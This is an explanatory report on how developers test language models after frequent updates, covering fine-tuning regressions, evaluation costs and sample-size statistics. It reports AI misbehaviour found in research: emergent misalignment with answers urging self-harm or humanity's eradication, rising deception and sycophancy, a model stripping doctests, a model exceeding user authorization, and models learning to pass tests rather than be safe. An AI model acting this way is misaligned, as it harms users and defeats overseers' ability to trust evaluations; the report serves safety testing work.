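# Coverage and cost in testing language models after frequent updates

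## Why a small update can change a model widely

A large language model generates text from patterns learned in training, which are stored in billions of numbers called weights. Developers continue training a model after its public release to correct faults, alter its tone or add abilities. A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights, and an update is any change that puts a new version of the model into use. Before a major release, developers test the candidate for competence, conduct and the ability to help with dangerous work such as cyberattacks, and they base the release decision on the results. Those results describe the checkpoint they tested. After an update the developer has a different checkpoint and must judge how much of the old evidence still applies.

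Training a model to change one behavior can also change others, because the same weights produce its refusals, its code and its small talk. Experiments since 2023 have repeatedly found changes in behaviors that nobody training the model would have had a reason to check. Testing only the behavior that the developer set out to change takes the least work, but it would miss these changes.

### What an update consists of

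In May 2025, a few days after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT too eager to please, OpenAI described its training procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The procedure starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own responses to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes highly scored kinds of response more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's final behavior, so adding a new signal can dilute the effect of the old ones.

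An update also often combines many small training changes that staff tested separately. In its early assessment of the withdrawn version, OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the damage together. Good test results for each change are therefore weak evidence that the combined model will behave well.

Such updates come often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. The pace quickened in 2026. On May 5, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). On May 28, it revised that model's style to reduce overlong and bullet-heavy answers (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). On June 25, Gangwar reported a further revision (*OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, 2026), which makes three versions in just over seven weeks. OpenAI began adding the next model,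 GPT-5.6 Sol, to ChatGPT on July 9. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Sol for work and programming on the 17th and a variant for everyday conversation on the 23rd (Exame, *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol*, 2026).

Not every update gets the same tests. In OpenAI's 2025 account, all candidates went through automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. The company kept two further checks mainly for potential frontier models: tests of whether a model could help cause severe harm, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out bad behavior. Someone therefore has to decide how large an update is before running the tests that would best show its size. OpenAI concluded from the episode that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

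Test results mean little without a point of comparison, so testers compare the new version of a model with an earlier one, called the baseline. The baseline doesn't have to be the version numbered just before the new one. OpenAI gave GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant because there was no GPT-5.4 Instant. A regression is a behavior that was acceptable in the baseline and is worse in the new version.

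### Harmless data, weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the standard demonstration that ordinary training can make a model less safe. The researchers collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They gave these instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's openly available Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that received a 5.

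The training data had no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a similar collection of questions and answers about images. The researchers trained each model on the data once. They used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) before and after training on a given dataset, so the prompt could not explain a difference.

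| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca increased the number of fully harmful responses from about 18 to about 105. A customer who checked only whether the model followed instructions better would have missed this increase.

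In every run with harmless data, on both models, safety degraded more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for the other categories. A tester who drew prompts only from those other categories would have reported a much milder problem. The outcome also depended on the training settings, as a higher learning rate (larger steps in training) and smaller batches generally did more harm with the same Alpaca data. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget part of its earlier safety training, or that helpfulness and caution may conflict, but they did not determine which explanation was correct.

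The effect is not limited to these old models. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing such damage, cites replications across several families of open models and treats any single safety benchmark as an unreliable summary of a model's safety. The literature review in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a Llama-2 model that lost some of its safety after training on grade-school mathematics. It also describes an attempt to find which harmless training examples do the most damage. Those examples contained lists, bullet points or mathematical formats.

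### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Qi and colleagues tested whether a model still refused, while Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested how a model answers innocent questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws, then asked it open questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), some of the answers told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to get quick cash, or argued for the eradication of humanity. A comparison model that Betley's group trained on secure code did not behave like this. This effect, in which narrow training produces harmful behavior far outside its subject, is called emergent misalignment.

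The measured rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions that Betley's group picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better estimate of what a tester would see. It is still far from negligible, and a coding test, the obvious check after training on code, would have missed the misaligned answers.

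Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts in eight categories. GPT-4o again became worse on all six of their benchmarks, by 13.4 percentage points on the new prompts and by 23.1 on a test of deception. They then trained 12 open models, each twice with different random seeds (numbers that determine the random elements of a training run). Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly misaligned both times. Three more did so in only one of the two runs. Two runs of the same recipe can therefore differ in whether they make a model misaligned, which is a reason to test the exact checkpoint that will be deployed.

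Schreiber and Goldstein regard the effect as an avoidable result of training for too long. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the coding skill and no detectable misalignment. But a developer can find that checkpoint only by running a broad test on many checkpoints, so they need a test that takes little compute.

Domingues and colleagues went wider, with eight open models and 13 training datasets, most of them not about code. For each of eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, they measured the rate r before training and the rate r′ after it, and expressed the change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

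Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A behavior that goes from 10% of responses to 55% has a Δ of 0.5. Averaged over datasets and behaviors, Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's score may be low because the training method worked poorly on its unusual architecture. Ministral also lost almost seven points of general capability, so part of its score may reflect that loss. The study used only one seed.

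The two papers' findings seem to conflict on how model size affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, and their worst case was a model with 14 billion. The choice of training data probably explains much of the difference. Insecure code had little effect on the smaller models in either study, but other datasets had a large effect.

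Domingues and colleagues compared their eight measurements with the eight questions from Betley's group. The single rate from those questions tracked the overall size of the change well (a rank correlation of 0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions although discrimination had shifted by 0.18, so a tester using only those questions would have passed some models that had plainly changed. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift of 0.079 but a shift of 0.425 in deception, a behavior already frequent before training.

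It is less certain whether harmless data can produce emergent misalignment, as distinct from weaker refusals. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones. They counted 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent answers as misaligned, about the level that others had reported for insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift in comparison models trained on the same prompts as their harmful datasets but with good answers.

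Superficial features of the training data also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), changing the format of the training prompts but not their content reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to the length of the responses in the training data. Both papers present the phenomenon as more fragile than its reputation suggests, and that seems right. Most small updates probably do not make a model malicious. But this fragility is a problem for testers, because if format, response length and random seed can determine the outcome, a developer cannot predict it from a description of the update.

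### A harmless example

Regressions can be unrelated to safety. A doctest is a short worked example in a Python function's documentation, which a tool can run to check that the function still works. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, gave models a programming task with doctests in the prompt and counted how many remained in the code they returned. Claude Haiku 3, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again.

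This was a single task, and these are successive models rather than minor revisions of one. Even so, the pattern is hard to anticipate. All the other models in that comparison preserved the doctests, and a score for whether the code works would not show that the tests were missing. A company whose software pipeline relied on the doctests would have found out after switching models.

### Full re-evaluation, sweeps and three ways to economize

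The safest response to an update is a full re-evaluation, which repeats all the tests behind a model's release, including expert red-teaming and long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Developers who release a new version every few weeks can rarely do this each time. They usually run a sweep instead, a cheap automated test of many behaviors at low depth, to find out whether anything has changed. A sweep has to leave most things out, and developers choose what to include in three main ways.

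- Sampling across categories means dividing prompts by type of behavior and drawing a set number from each. It guards against the unevenness that Qi and colleagues found, at the price of few prompts in any one category.
- A fixed probe set is an unchanging list of prompts for properties known to break. Doctests could go on such a list now, but the list would not have caught their disappearance the first time.
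- Putting catastrophic-risk claims first means retesting, before anything else, the claims that a model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as help build a biological weapon. A developer may have released the model on the strength of those claims, and an error there would cost far more than a lapse in tone.

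## What full re-evaluation costs and when a cheaper sweep pays

How often a developer can run a full re-evaluation depends on what it spends on model calls (the charge for running the model on each prompt), graders, long agent runs, expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, and on the delay between finishing a model and getting its results. The published figures come from different organizations, years and models, so they show the rough size of each item but can't be added up to give a total.

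### Model calls and graders

The cheapest tests consist of a prompt and a single answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a safety sweep of realistic size. Each model answered the same 88 tasks, which produced 16,458 responses per model, and another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded every final answer. The previous generation went through the same pipeline to provide a baseline. If each response and its grade together cost 30 cents, a sweep of this size would cost about $5,000 per model.

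Such a sweep takes little compute partly because it samples each prompt only a few times. According to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one to three samples per prompt are enough for broad coverage but not for estimating how often a failure would recur in repeated use. That estimate requires many samples of the same prompt, which takes more compute.

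Harder tasks cost more because models reason at length before answering. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, put the cost of running its Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.5 at about $1,500. The Decoder reported that by February 2026 the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was $2,486. The company sometimes revises the index, so different tests may account for part of the increase. A model's reasoning effort setting also affects the cost. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis paid $0.82 per task for GPT-6 Astra at its lowest reasoning effort and $3.26 at its highest. Testing only at the lowest effort would save about three quarters of the money but leave the strongest setting untested.

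The price of a token (the word fragment in which providers bill) has generally fallen, but testing the newest models can still become more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) took three benchmarks covering scientific knowledge, mathematics and software repair, and multiplied the tokens each model used by market prices from April 2024 to November 2025. A given score became roughly five to ten times cheaper to reach each year. But running the best model of the moment became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the bill rises tenfold.

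The dataset has only five to seven record-setting entries per benchmark, so the exact rate for frontier models is uncertain. Even so, a fine-tuning provider that keeps retesting a small model of fixed ability can expect its testing bills to fall, while a frontier developer should budget for an increase even if it never adds a test.

Grading an agent's work can cost more than running the agent. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running the agent on the full set at about $8,000. Grading with the small model o3-mini adds $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. Grading with the larger o1 would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice the cost of running the agent.

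### Long agent runs

An agent test gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps, so a single task can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. The best public account of the cost is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each.

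The cost per agent is more useful to a developer with one new version to test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives a median of roughly $800 for one agent on a selection of the leaderboard's benchmarks, calculated from the leaderboard's records. Expensive models cost far more. The highest recorded costs for each benchmark add up to about $7,600, including $2,829 for GAIA, a test of general assistance.

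These prices are mostly for a single attempt at each task, but an agent's results can vary between attempts. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's total cost to about $320,000. By the same arithmetic, testing one new version would cost about $6,400 at the median and $61,000 at the maximum.

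Shortened benchmarks have saved only a modest amount of computation for agents. On older question-and-answer suites, researchers cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For agents, Ndzomga kept only tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking, but predictions of the actual scores became much less reliable. When Ndzomga tested agents built on unfamiliar software, even the best method of choosing tasks misordered about one pair of agents in ten. Successive versions of a model are often close in ability, and close pairs are the easiest to misorder. A shortened benchmark is therefore less suited to finding regressions than to compiling a leaderboard, and Ndzomga recommends full runs for monitoring drift and after major changes in capability.

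Cutting each run short to save money carries a different risk, because a developer could conclude that a model is incapable when it had only reached its computation limit. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes its measured ability. The institute had already found that modest limits understate what models can do in cyberattacks.

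### Experts and volunteers

Prices for expert red-teaming are hard to find, but staffing gives some idea of what a thorough outside assessment takes. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six to work inside the company for four months, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is 24 person-months, which would cost $360,000 at an assumed $15,000 per person-month. The assignment is broader than red-teaming, since Apollo will also examine the training process and internal use.

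Trials with human participants are even harder to repeat. Developers want to know whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and written questions can't settle that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Participants worked in an equipped biosafety laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

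In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better on some intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

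Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. Paying them an assumed $20 an hour would have cost roughly $450,000, not counting staff, equipment and materials. The trial was still too small, because far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected. They calculated afterwards that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial comparing two successive versions of a model would probably need many more people, because the difference between versions is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none.

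The models also changed during the trial, which began on June 26, 2025. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026. The laboratory work alone took longer than OpenAI took to go through three default ChatGPT models in the spring of 2026. A developer can run such a trial occasionally to learn how well cheaper tests predict how much a model helps people in practice, but can't run one for each version.

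### Waiting for results

More computers can shorten automated tests. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for their benchmarks from weeks to hours by spreading the work over hundreds of virtual machines. Spending more does less to shorten tests that involve people, who need time to learn how a model behaves, and a larger budget would not have made the cell cultures in the laboratory trial grow faster.

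Commercial pressure discourages long tests. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the Financial Times, reported that testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3. OpenAI attributed part of the reduction to automation, but people involved in the testing complained that it was less thorough. The company has since moved somewhat in the other direction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of a model's development and deployment, and acknowledges that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

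A test can also delay a release by finding a fault. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorized, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported. The delay also made users wait for an improvement, since the model was less prone than its predecessors to laziness, such as giving up when a task became difficult.

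### What a developer pays for only once

Some of this work only has to be done once. Before Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. PaperBench needed a grading scheme with 8,316 separate criteria, and RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, needed 71 attempts by human experts for comparison. A developer can reuse all of this for the next version, but has to repeat the model calls, grading, red-teaming and waiting each time.

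A developer can save the earlier version's responses as a baseline and compare every later version with them, but has to rerun or regrade the baseline after changing the prompts, the grader or the software around the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind an unchanged model name without notice. Companies that rent a model from such a provider may be unable to run the old baseline again.

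With enough versions, recurring costs make up most of the total. Pythia, a research project on how models develop during training, released 2,464 checkpoints. Hugging Face cites researchers who studied such cases and warned that testing checkpoints can cost more than the original training. The developer of a small model might spend more on testing than on training while looking for the last checkpoint before misalignment appears.

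### A formula for the yearly cost

Spending less on tests makes sense only if the savings exceed the harm from the additional regressions that reach users. A simple formula puts both on one scale:

yearly cost = test costs + missed regressions × harm of each

Harm includes lost customers, repair costs, legal claims and injury to other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will test less than is best for society.

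In this invented example, a developer releases 50 updates a year, and four of them contain a regression. A full re-evaluation costs $400,000, which would cover repeated agent tests and some weeks of expert work but not a laboratory trial. Its sensitivity is 95%, meaning it flags 95% of real regressions. A sweep costs $5,000 and has a sensitivity of 70%.

Running the full set on every update costs 50 × $400,000 = $20 million a year and misses 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 regressions a year, or one every five years. The cheaper policy runs a sweep on every update, for a total of $250,000, and a full re-evaluation after each of five alarms and on two scheduled dates, for $2.8 million. Together these cost $3.05 million. On average, 2.8 of the five alarms are real and 2.2 are false. If the full re-evaluation confirms every real regression the sweep flags, this policy misses 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 regressions a year,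 before counting any that the scheduled re-evaluations catch.

Full testing therefore costs $16.95 million more and prevents one additional miss. It pays only if a miss costs more than about $17 million. In general, with R regressions a year, the break-even harm is:

H = (cost of full testing − cost of the cheaper policy) / (R × (full sensitivity − sweep sensitivity))

Even the sweep isn't worth its price if a missed regression does little enough harm. A developer that ran only the two scheduled tests would spend $800,000 and miss all four regressions until the next test date. Adding sweeps and the full tests they trigger costs another $2.25 million and stops 2.8 regressions, or about $800,000 per regression stopped. On these numbers, the sweep policy is the best of the three when a missed regression costs between $0.8 million and $17 million.

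### The inputs that matter most

Each row of the table changes only one input of the invented example. The number of real alarms depends on the number of regressions and the sweep's sensitivity. False alarms stay at 2.2 a year unless the row changes them.

| Changed input | Harm per miss above which full testing pays |
|---|---|
| None | $17 million |
| Sweep costs $50,000 instead of $5,000 | $15 million |
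| 15 false alarms a year instead of 2.2 | $12 million |
| Full re-evaluation costs $1 million instead of $400,000 | $43 million |
| Full sensitivity is 80% instead of 95% | $42 million |
| Sweep sensitivity is 40% instead of 70% | $8 million |
| Sweep sensitivity is 90% instead of 70% | $83 million |
| 1 regression a year instead of 4 | $71 million |
| 12 regressions a year instead of 4 | $5 million |

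The sweep's price matters much less than its sensitivity. Making the sweep ten times as expensive moves the threshold for full testing by about $2 million, while changing its sensitivity can move the threshold by a factor of ten. So a developer with money to spare should usually try a better sweep before testing everything in full. If a $50,000 sweep reached 90% sensitivity, it would be preferable to the $5,000 sweep once a miss cost more than about $3.2 million, and full testing on every update would not pay until a miss cost about $72 million. Whether more money buys that much sensitivity depends on the number of prompts and what they cover.

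The threshold depends less on the number of updates than on the chance that any one of them has gone wrong. Testing costs and regressions fall together when there are fewer updates, so with 12 a year and the same share of regressions and false alarms, the threshold is about $14 million. A developer who can identify risky updates in advance could save a good deal by running full tests only on those, but the fine-tuning experiments give little reason for confidence in such forecasts.

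Full tests may be less sensitive than people usually assume. An expensive test can still be insensitive, as with the laboratory trial, which had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubled effect. The example also favors the cheaper policy by assuming that full tests confirm every real alarm. If they confirmed only 95%, that policy would miss 1.34 regressions a year, and the threshold would fall to about $15 million.

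Delay, by contrast, favors the cheaper sweep. Suppose each full re-evaluation holds up a release for ten days, at a cost of $20,000 a day. Delays then add $10 million a year to the cost of full testing. They add $1 million to the cost of the sweep, for its five alarms, if the scheduled tests run on versions already in use. This raises the threshold to about $26 million. With an update nearly every week, each new version would also be ready before the tests on the last one had finished.

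The largest uncertainty is the harm, because an average can hide a rare disaster. If one regression in a hundred caused $2 billion of damage, that would add $20 million to the expected harm of each miss, enough to justify full testing in the original example. With four regressions a year, such a disaster would happen about once in 25 years, so a developer's own records would probably contain no trace of it. A sweep might also be worse at catching this kind of regression than its overall sensitivity suggests. But the risk only justifies repeating the tests that bear on that danger, rather than every test on every update. This is the reasoning behind retesting catastrophic-risk claims first and behind the triggers in developers' policies.

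### Models that keep learning in use

The formula counts updates, which assumes that the model stays fixed between them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, where this assumption fails because a model's weights change as people use it. A chatbot that looks up notes from earlier conversations is different because its weights stay the same.

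The article's example is an imaginary programming assistant that learns from users' reactions. Some users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have legitimate reasons for asking, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant learns that giving way usually leaves people satisfied, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. The original test results no longer reflect how it handles such requests, even though nobody attacked it or released an update. As of January 2026, the article described continual learning at scale as still fairly distant for frontier models.

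Testing every version has no meaning for such a system, and the developer has to choose a time between tests instead. Suppose that each test costs c dollars and finds every regression, that R regressions arise each year, and that each causes harm at a rate of h dollars a year until a test finds it. With T years between tests, a regression lasts T/2 on average. The yearly cost is c/T + RhT/2, which is lowest when:

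T = √(2c / (Rh))

With four regressions a year and harm of $10 million a year from each (both figures again invented), a $5,000 sweep should run about every six days. A $400,000 re-evaluation, if it were the only test, should run about every seven weeks. It costs 80 times as much but should run about a ninth as often, because the best interval grows with the square root of the price. These intervals assume that a test finds every regression, which is optimistic. Repeating a sweep can catch regressions missed by chance, but not those in behavior that none of its prompts test.

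The Oxford article warns that constant testing could become training material, so that the model learns to pass tests instead of learning to be safe. A developer can largely avoid this by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. But the model people use keeps learning and diverges from the tested copy. If each customer's model learned separately, the developer would have as many versions to test as customers.

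The article also proposes logging what a model learns and limiting how far it may drift from its tested state, with automatic re-evaluation when it passes a limit. Passing a limit would give a definite moment to test, much as a distinct update does. Choosing how to measure drift is difficult, because a small change in the weights could still make the model comply with a request it used to refuse, and measuring drift by behavior requires a sweep.

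## How many prompts it takes to detect a change

A sweep's sensitivity affected the yearly cost far more than its price did, and sensitivity depends largely on the number of prompts. A model that fails on 1% of some kind of prompt will average four failures per 400, but without changing, it could easily fail twice in one run of 400 and seven times in the next. Testers therefore have to decide how large a difference to treat as real, which determines how many regressions they miss and how many harmless updates they flag.

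### Comparing two failure rates

Suppose a tester draws prompts at random from one category, gives n of them to the baseline and another n to the new version, and has a grader mark each response as a pass or a failure. If the true failure rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of prompts each version needs is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

z₁ depends on how many false alarms the tester will accept. It is 1.96 at the 5% level, where 5% of comparisons raise an alarm when nothing has changed. z₂ depends on the sensitivity, which statisticians call power, and is 0.84 for a sensitivity of 80%. The expression in square brackets measures the random variation in the two results.

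For a rise from 1% to 2%, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85, the sum in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. Detecting the rise therefore takes about 2,300 prompts for each version.

That covers one category. A sweep of 40 categories makes 40 comparisons, each with its own chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 40 (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of any false alarm in the sweep at 5% or less. It also raises z₁ to 3.23 and the requirement to about 4,900 prompts per category, or 196,000 per version. At the 30 cents per graded response assumed earlier, each version would cost about $59,000 to test.

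| Change in failure rate | Prompts per version, one category | Prompts per category, corrected for 40 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 49,600 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 4,900 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 590 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 | 910 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 410 |
| 5.5% to 31.8% | 30 | 65 |

The last row is the change that Qi and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5 Turbo after harmless fine-tuning. They used 330 prompts, but about 30 would usually have been enough. Damage on that scale takes few prompts to find if the sweep covers the right behavior. The doubling in the first row is harder to detect. It takes roughly 23.5/p₁ prompts, so the number needed goes up tenfold each time the original failure rate goes down tenfold.

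A sweep of 16,000 responses, about the size of the one in the K2-Horizon report, allows 400 prompts for each of 40 equal categories. With the correction, it has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a behavior's rate from 1% to a little over 6%, but it would miss most doublings.

### Asking both versions the same prompts

The formula assumes that the two versions answer different prompts. When they answer the same ones, part of the noise cancels, because a prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question wherever possible, and gives a sample-size formula for doing so. For pass-or-fail grading with one response per prompt, it reduces to:

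n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (f − δ²) / δ²

Here δ is the net rise in the failure rate, and the flip rate f is the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%, δ is 0.01.

| Prompts that flip | Prompts needed, one category | Corrected for 40 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 2.96% (the two versions fail independently) | 2,300 | 4,900 |
| 2% | 1,560 | 3,300 |
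| 1.5% | 1,170 | 2,470 |
| 1% (every flip is for the worse) | 780 | 1,640 |

In the best case, pairing cuts the number of prompts by two thirds. The last row is easy to check by hand. If an update has changed nothing, a flip is as likely to be an improvement as a deterioration, and six flips would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time. With 780 prompts and a true rise of one percentage point, a tester would expect about eight flips.

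Pairing results by prompt saves more when the same prompts fail on each run. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so even an unchanged model passes some prompts on one run and fails them on another. If every prompt in a category had the same 1% chance of failing, two runs of one model would disagree on about 2% of prompts, and pairing would save nothing. Running the baseline twice on the same prompts shows how common these disagreements are.

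Failures that occur in only some responses to a prompt may be very common in tests of refusals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, open, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With ordinary random sampling and 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27.1%. Many of these failures occur only occasionally, and pairing helps less with them than with prompts that fail every time.

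At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable word. Miller advises against using this setting to remove randomness from tests, because it changes the behavior under test and can even make the average score noisier. In Angell's experiment, it would have hidden most of the requests that could go wrong.

Sampling several responses to each prompt is safer. In Miller's 198-question example, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, but takes ten times as many model calls. By the same formula, using those calls on 1,980 different questions would reduce it to 4.2 points. Repeated sampling is mainly useful when good prompts are scarce, or when the tester wants to know how often a particular prompt fails.

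Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model's answers to questions on the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this, the margin of error became about three times as wide, so the questions carried roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The same would apply to a sweep that filled its categories by varying a few templates.

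### When nothing fails

For the most serious behaviors, both versions will often pass every prompt. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean results solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately:

p = 3/n

If a test of n prompts produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, provided the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. The failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean responses, or 0.1% after 3,000. A category with 400 clean responses could have a failure rate as high as 0.75%, which would mean 7,500 failures a day on a service that received a million such requests daily.

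Two clean results are therefore weak evidence of whether a rare behavior has changed. If an update raised a failure rate a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the new version would still have a 67% chance of passing all 400 prompts. Angell and colleagues point out that at a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces one harmful output a day on average. Ruling out a rate that high takes three million clean responses, which would cost about $900,000 at 30 cents each.

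A developer with access to the weights can reduce this number through importance sampling, which means making the rare event more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, and sampled from the altered model. They then weighted each harmful response by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered one. A harmful response that the altered model writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

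The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. The researchers could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 harmless responses from the original model would only show that the rate of harmful ones was probably below 0.6%. The tests covered small models that answered once without extended reasoning, and a language model judged the responses for harm. A company that rents a model without access to its weights can't use the method in this form.

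However, a precise estimate of one prompt's failure rate may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance for the worst rewording of it. Such rewordings are extreme cases, picked as the most harmful of 25, but they suggest that when testing for rare failures, trying many differently worded prompts matters more than measuring the exact failure rate of each.

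### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A tester can measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, instead of waiting for one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these measurements to predict the worst case among far more prompts than the tester has tried. The method has four steps.

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behavior. This can be a tiny number even if no sampled response ever shows it.
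2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to the point that one prompt in n would exceed, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

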